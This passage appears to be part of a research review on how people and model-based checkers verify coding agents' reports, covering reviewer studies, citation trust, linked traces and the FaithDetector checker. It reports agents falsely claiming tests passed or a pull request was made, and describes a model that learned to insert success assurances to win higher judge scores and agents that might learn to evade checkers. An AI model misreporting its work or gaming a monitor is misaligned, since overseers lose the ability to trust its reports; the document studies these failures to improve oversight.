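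Suppose a customer asks the shop to delete her data. The shop can delete the log, but a memory item based on it may still contain her details, and so may later items based on that one. Links between items and their sources would help the shop find them all. Deleting a line of the log would also break a hash chain computed from the full text. The shop could avoid this by computing the chain from a fingerprint of each line and keeping the fingerprints when it deletes the text. Nobody could then check a memory item against the deleted text it relied on, so an agent should treat the item as unsupported until it finds other evidence.

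## Whether people and models can check the links

A link between a claim and its evidence only helps if somebody follows it and judges the evidence correctly. The shop's owner, for example, might see that "All tests pass" has a link and never open it.

### How developers review an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents in their jobs. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the result afterwards, often with the help of shortcuts:

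- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanation or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the work involved a library or language they didn't know.

The first two shortcuts are risky because agents often depart from their plans, and several of the mistaken reports from SWE-chat came with passing tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues still see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers have to understand code they didn't write and review it again each time the agent fixes something. One developer asks the agent to run tests because the results are easier to review than the code.

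One developer reads and approves every line of code that belongs to a larger system, since colleagues will ask how it works. But reading every line isn't enough if the reader lacks the knowledge to judge it. Another developer reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and shipped the feature.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. Also, because the interviews describe habits, they can't show how many mistakes the developers miss.

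In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. Three read the plan closely. While the agent wrote and ran the code, two looked around the room. Once the Excel file seemed right, none of the four changed the code further. The researchers then asked about the script without letting the engineers look at it again. None could say how many functions it had, and only two could explain what the first one did.

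Reviewers don't need to remember the number of functions, and four people are too few to represent a profession. But the engineers' behaviour fits the interviews. They checked the visible result first and looked into the process only if something seemed wrong. One engineer spotted inconsistencies in the output and had the agent correct them. This way of reviewing saves effort, but it misses mistakes that leave the visible result looking right.

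### Mistakes that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and wrong in four. The wrong code failed a set of automatic checks in two tasks and passed them in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could reread the requirements, inspect the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing over the work.

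Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases and handed over faulty code in the other 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings were nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. In the first round of three tasks, for example, the average was 4.12 when they missed it and 4.30 when they fixed it.

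The time participants spent was a better guide than their confidence. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that a longer review would have caught more. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were also a better guide. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed.

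People with more Python skill fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed.

Participants improved during the session, fixing 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, but participants had also learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. A visible failure seemed to make people alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, and the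 tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

### Citations that raise trust without being read

In those experiments, people trusted faulty code because it had passed some tests. A citation can have a similar effect on an answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. In March 2024, 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw pages the software had picked at random from those cited for earlier participants' questions.

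In one study, people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The number of citations had a small effect, and the paper's test statistics imply that it explained less than 1% of the variation in trust ratings. The test treats the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the result is less certain than it looks.

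Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. This may overstate how much they read, because they could see a page's address by hovering over the citation number. Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

The software added even the relevant citations after ChatGPT had answered, by searching the web for pages that matched the answer and attaching the top results. Participants therefore trusted answers more because of sources that ChatGPT hadn't used to produce them. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show that citations made people accept more false ones.

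### Links into the trace

A reviewer of an agent's work needs links to specific steps in the trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface with such links and compared it with an ordinary trace. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, and ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

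In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace, which lists the agent's steps and shows screenshots. They found it long and repetitive and missed small mistakes that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed. In another task, the log listed three items added to a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log.

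The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three kinds, so these figures don't establish which is best. Some participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and others because the interface displayed evidence for it.

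For the third study, the researchers linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots in the trace. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the linked one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The paper reports percentages and averages, which imply the counts in the first two rows:

| | Ordinary trace | Linked trace |
|---|---|---|
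| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The links didn't help participants catch any more wrong answers. Participants may have caught them faster, but that could be due to chance. The more troubling result is that participants' doubt was a useful warning only with the ordinary trace. With it, they were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, but that difference disappeared with the linked trace. Each average for wrong answers comes from only 11 judgements, so the true size of the effect is very uncertain. HANSEL's users, who checked agents' answers on reopened web pages, also showed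 a clearer gain in confidence than in accuracy.

The design of the links may explain part of this. The researchers made them by hand and followed the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface marked that requirement with a green tick, so a participant who trusted the tick was trusting the agent. The study doesn't show what would have happened if somebody had checked the links independently. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

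Participants found the list of assumptions helpful because it drew their attention to choices the agent had made without asking. The links were less helpful for judging what the agent had missed. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

### Two model checkers with very different results

A language model can check every claim in a report, which few developers have time to do. Two studies tested this on reports from SWE-chat. In one, the model agreed with a human only slightly more often than chance would predict, but in the other it agreed with the human labels on about 96% of claims.

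The poor result comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who used a model to judge the claims that their matching rules couldn't place. To test the model, they judged by hand whether any action in the log supported each of 99 such claims, without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The model judged 67% of the claims supported and the human 36%. Two judges who gave random verdicts at those rates would agree about 45% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement the two achieved:

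Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

The model was too lenient, accepting 37 of the 63 claims that the human judged unsupported. Some of the hand-checked claims were plainly unsupported. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched through test files and never run a test. In another, it claimed to have created a pull request, but according to the log, it had only inspected existing records. After this check, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

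FaithDetector, the checker that Yang and colleagues built, produced the good result. It gives GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the complete report and the part of the session that came before the report. Yang and colleagues instruct the model to look for the kinds of mistake that agents had admitted in other sessions. For each claim it finds, the model returns a judgement with the evidence and its reasons. The researchers compared this with a plain prompt that gave the same model the same records and asked it only to find unfaithful claims.

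The published rates for the 2,356 test claims imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the results with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector flagged 463 claims in all, so its F1 for unfaithful claims is 2 × 421 ÷ (463 + 484), or 88.9%. Its F1 for faithful claims is 97.2%. Its macro-F1 is 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the plain prompt.

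Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Most claims were faithful, so a checker that never flagged any would be correct on 79% of all claims but have a macro-F1 of 44%.

FaithDetector caught a false claim that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls. The code used a "Load more" button instead. The plain prompt missed the error. FaithDetector was too strict in another case, where an agent reported that an installation command had generated a file. The file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

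### Why the results differ

The two studies report different metrics, but their counts make it possible to calculate both metrics for all three checkers:

| | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model | Plain prompt | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Macro-F1 | 55.5% | 80.4% | 93.1% |
| Unsupported or unfaithful claims caught | 41% | 60% | 87% |
| Share of claims that humans judged unsupported or unfaithful | 64% | 21% | 21% |

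The choice of metric doesn't explain the gap, since both metrics rank the checkers in the same order. The larger share of unsupported claims in the first study doesn't explain much of it either. If FaithDetector kept its error rates on a sample where 64% of claims were unsupported, its kappa would still be about 0.81.

Better instructions account for some of the difference. FaithDetector did clearly better than the plain prompt with the same model and records. This may be partly because the same team wrote FaithDetector's instructions and the labelling rules, so the instructions could reflect what the team counted as a mistake. But the plain prompt also did much better than the model in the first study, so detailed instructions can't be the whole explanation.

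Which model judges the claims probably matters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't explicitly name the one they used, but they used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for other steps. GPT-6 Astra is newer and much more capable than Haiku. Haiku also belongs to the same family as the models behind most SWE-chat sessions. They cite research showing that models can favour text from their own family, so if Haiku was the judge, this bias might have contributed to the leniency.

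The claims in the first study were also harder, because they were the ones left over after simple rules had failed and so were less likely to name a file or command. The model in that study received one claim with a set of candidate actions, whereas GPT-6 Astra could search the session. The human labels were less settled too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich at first allowed "partial" as a verdict, and 77% of their judgements were "partial". They then had to label every claim as either supported or unsupported. They don't report labels from a second person, so it isn't clear how often two people would have agreed.

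By contrast, Yang and colleagues left out claims that the records couldn't settle. This makes sense for measuring errors, but it removes some of the cases that a reviewer would find hardest. Their rules were also more generous to the agent, in that a claim didn't count as unfaithful solely because it lacked a test. A second researcher verified the labels, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels might share some of the detector's errors.

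The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Researchers could find out by running each model on the other study's claims and having several people label both sets. Until then, a kappa or macro-F1 from one study isn't a safe estimate of how a checker would do with a different model or on private company code. FaithDetector's result does show that a capable model can find most unfaithful claims in the kind of reports Yang and colleagues tested it on.

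### Training agents against a checker

A developer could also use a checker during training, rewarding an agent when its reports pass. Yang and colleagues warn that the agent might learn to evade the checker instead of reporting more accurately. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a system in which a model predicts what an agent's tools will return. During training, the model learned to insert assurances of success into the predicted tool outputs. A judge model gave it higher scores, although its predictions were no more accurate.

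Confident wording alone won't fool every judge. In another cited experiment, a fixed persuasive response that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. Responses built to exploit the judge did better. Training can produce such responses without anyone designing them, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score.

Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 unfaithful claims and a checker catches 87 of them, roughly the share that FaithDetector catches. If training removed only those 87, 13 would remain and the checker would find none of them. If the agent instead learned to reword the 87 so that the checker missed them, all 100 would remain and the checker would still find none. To tell these outcomes apart, someone would have to examine a sample by hand or use a checker that played no part in the training.

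An agent could also avoid false claims by saying very little. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by keeping the work fixed and scoring three versions of the report. For the shop agent, these might be:

- "All tests pass."
- "The seven export tests passed before my last edit. I haven't run the full test suite."
- "I changed some code, but I can't confirm whether anything works."

All three should get the same score for the work, because the code is identical. The second should get the highest score for reporting. The third avoids a false claim about the tests but omits a result the owner could use. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether training with such scores would make reports more accurate or slow the agents' progress on their tasks.

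### Checking reports in large numbers

Even an accurate checker leaves people many claims to review when there are many reports. At the rates in Yang and colleagues' test, 1,000 reports would contain about 5,760 claims, and FaithDetector would flag about 1,130 of them. About 100 of those flags would be wrong, and the checker would miss about 150 unfaithful claims. Reviewers could check only the flagged claims, about a fifth of the total, and still see most of the unfaithful ones, provided the rates held for their own agents.

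The kind of claim the checker misses matters as much as the number it misses. A wrong count of to-do files is usually harmless, while a false claim that a security fix is running could leave a service exposed. Yang and colleagues recommend that reviewers concentrate on the claims they rely on when deciding what to merge, deploy or build on. Reviewers should open the evidence for those claims even if the checker did not flag them.

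Reviewers could also examine a random sample of the claims that the checker didn't flag. In the test, about 3% of these were unfaithful, so a sample of 100 would typically contain about three. A much higher number after a change of model or scaffold would suggest that the checker had stopped working well.

How an interface presents the checker's results could undo some of the benefit. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, reviewers saw green ticks that sometimes repeated the agent's mistakes, and became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. A tick beside every unflagged claim could have the same effect. A safer design would label those claims "no problem found by the checker" and reserve the tick for claims whose evidence a person has opened and judged.
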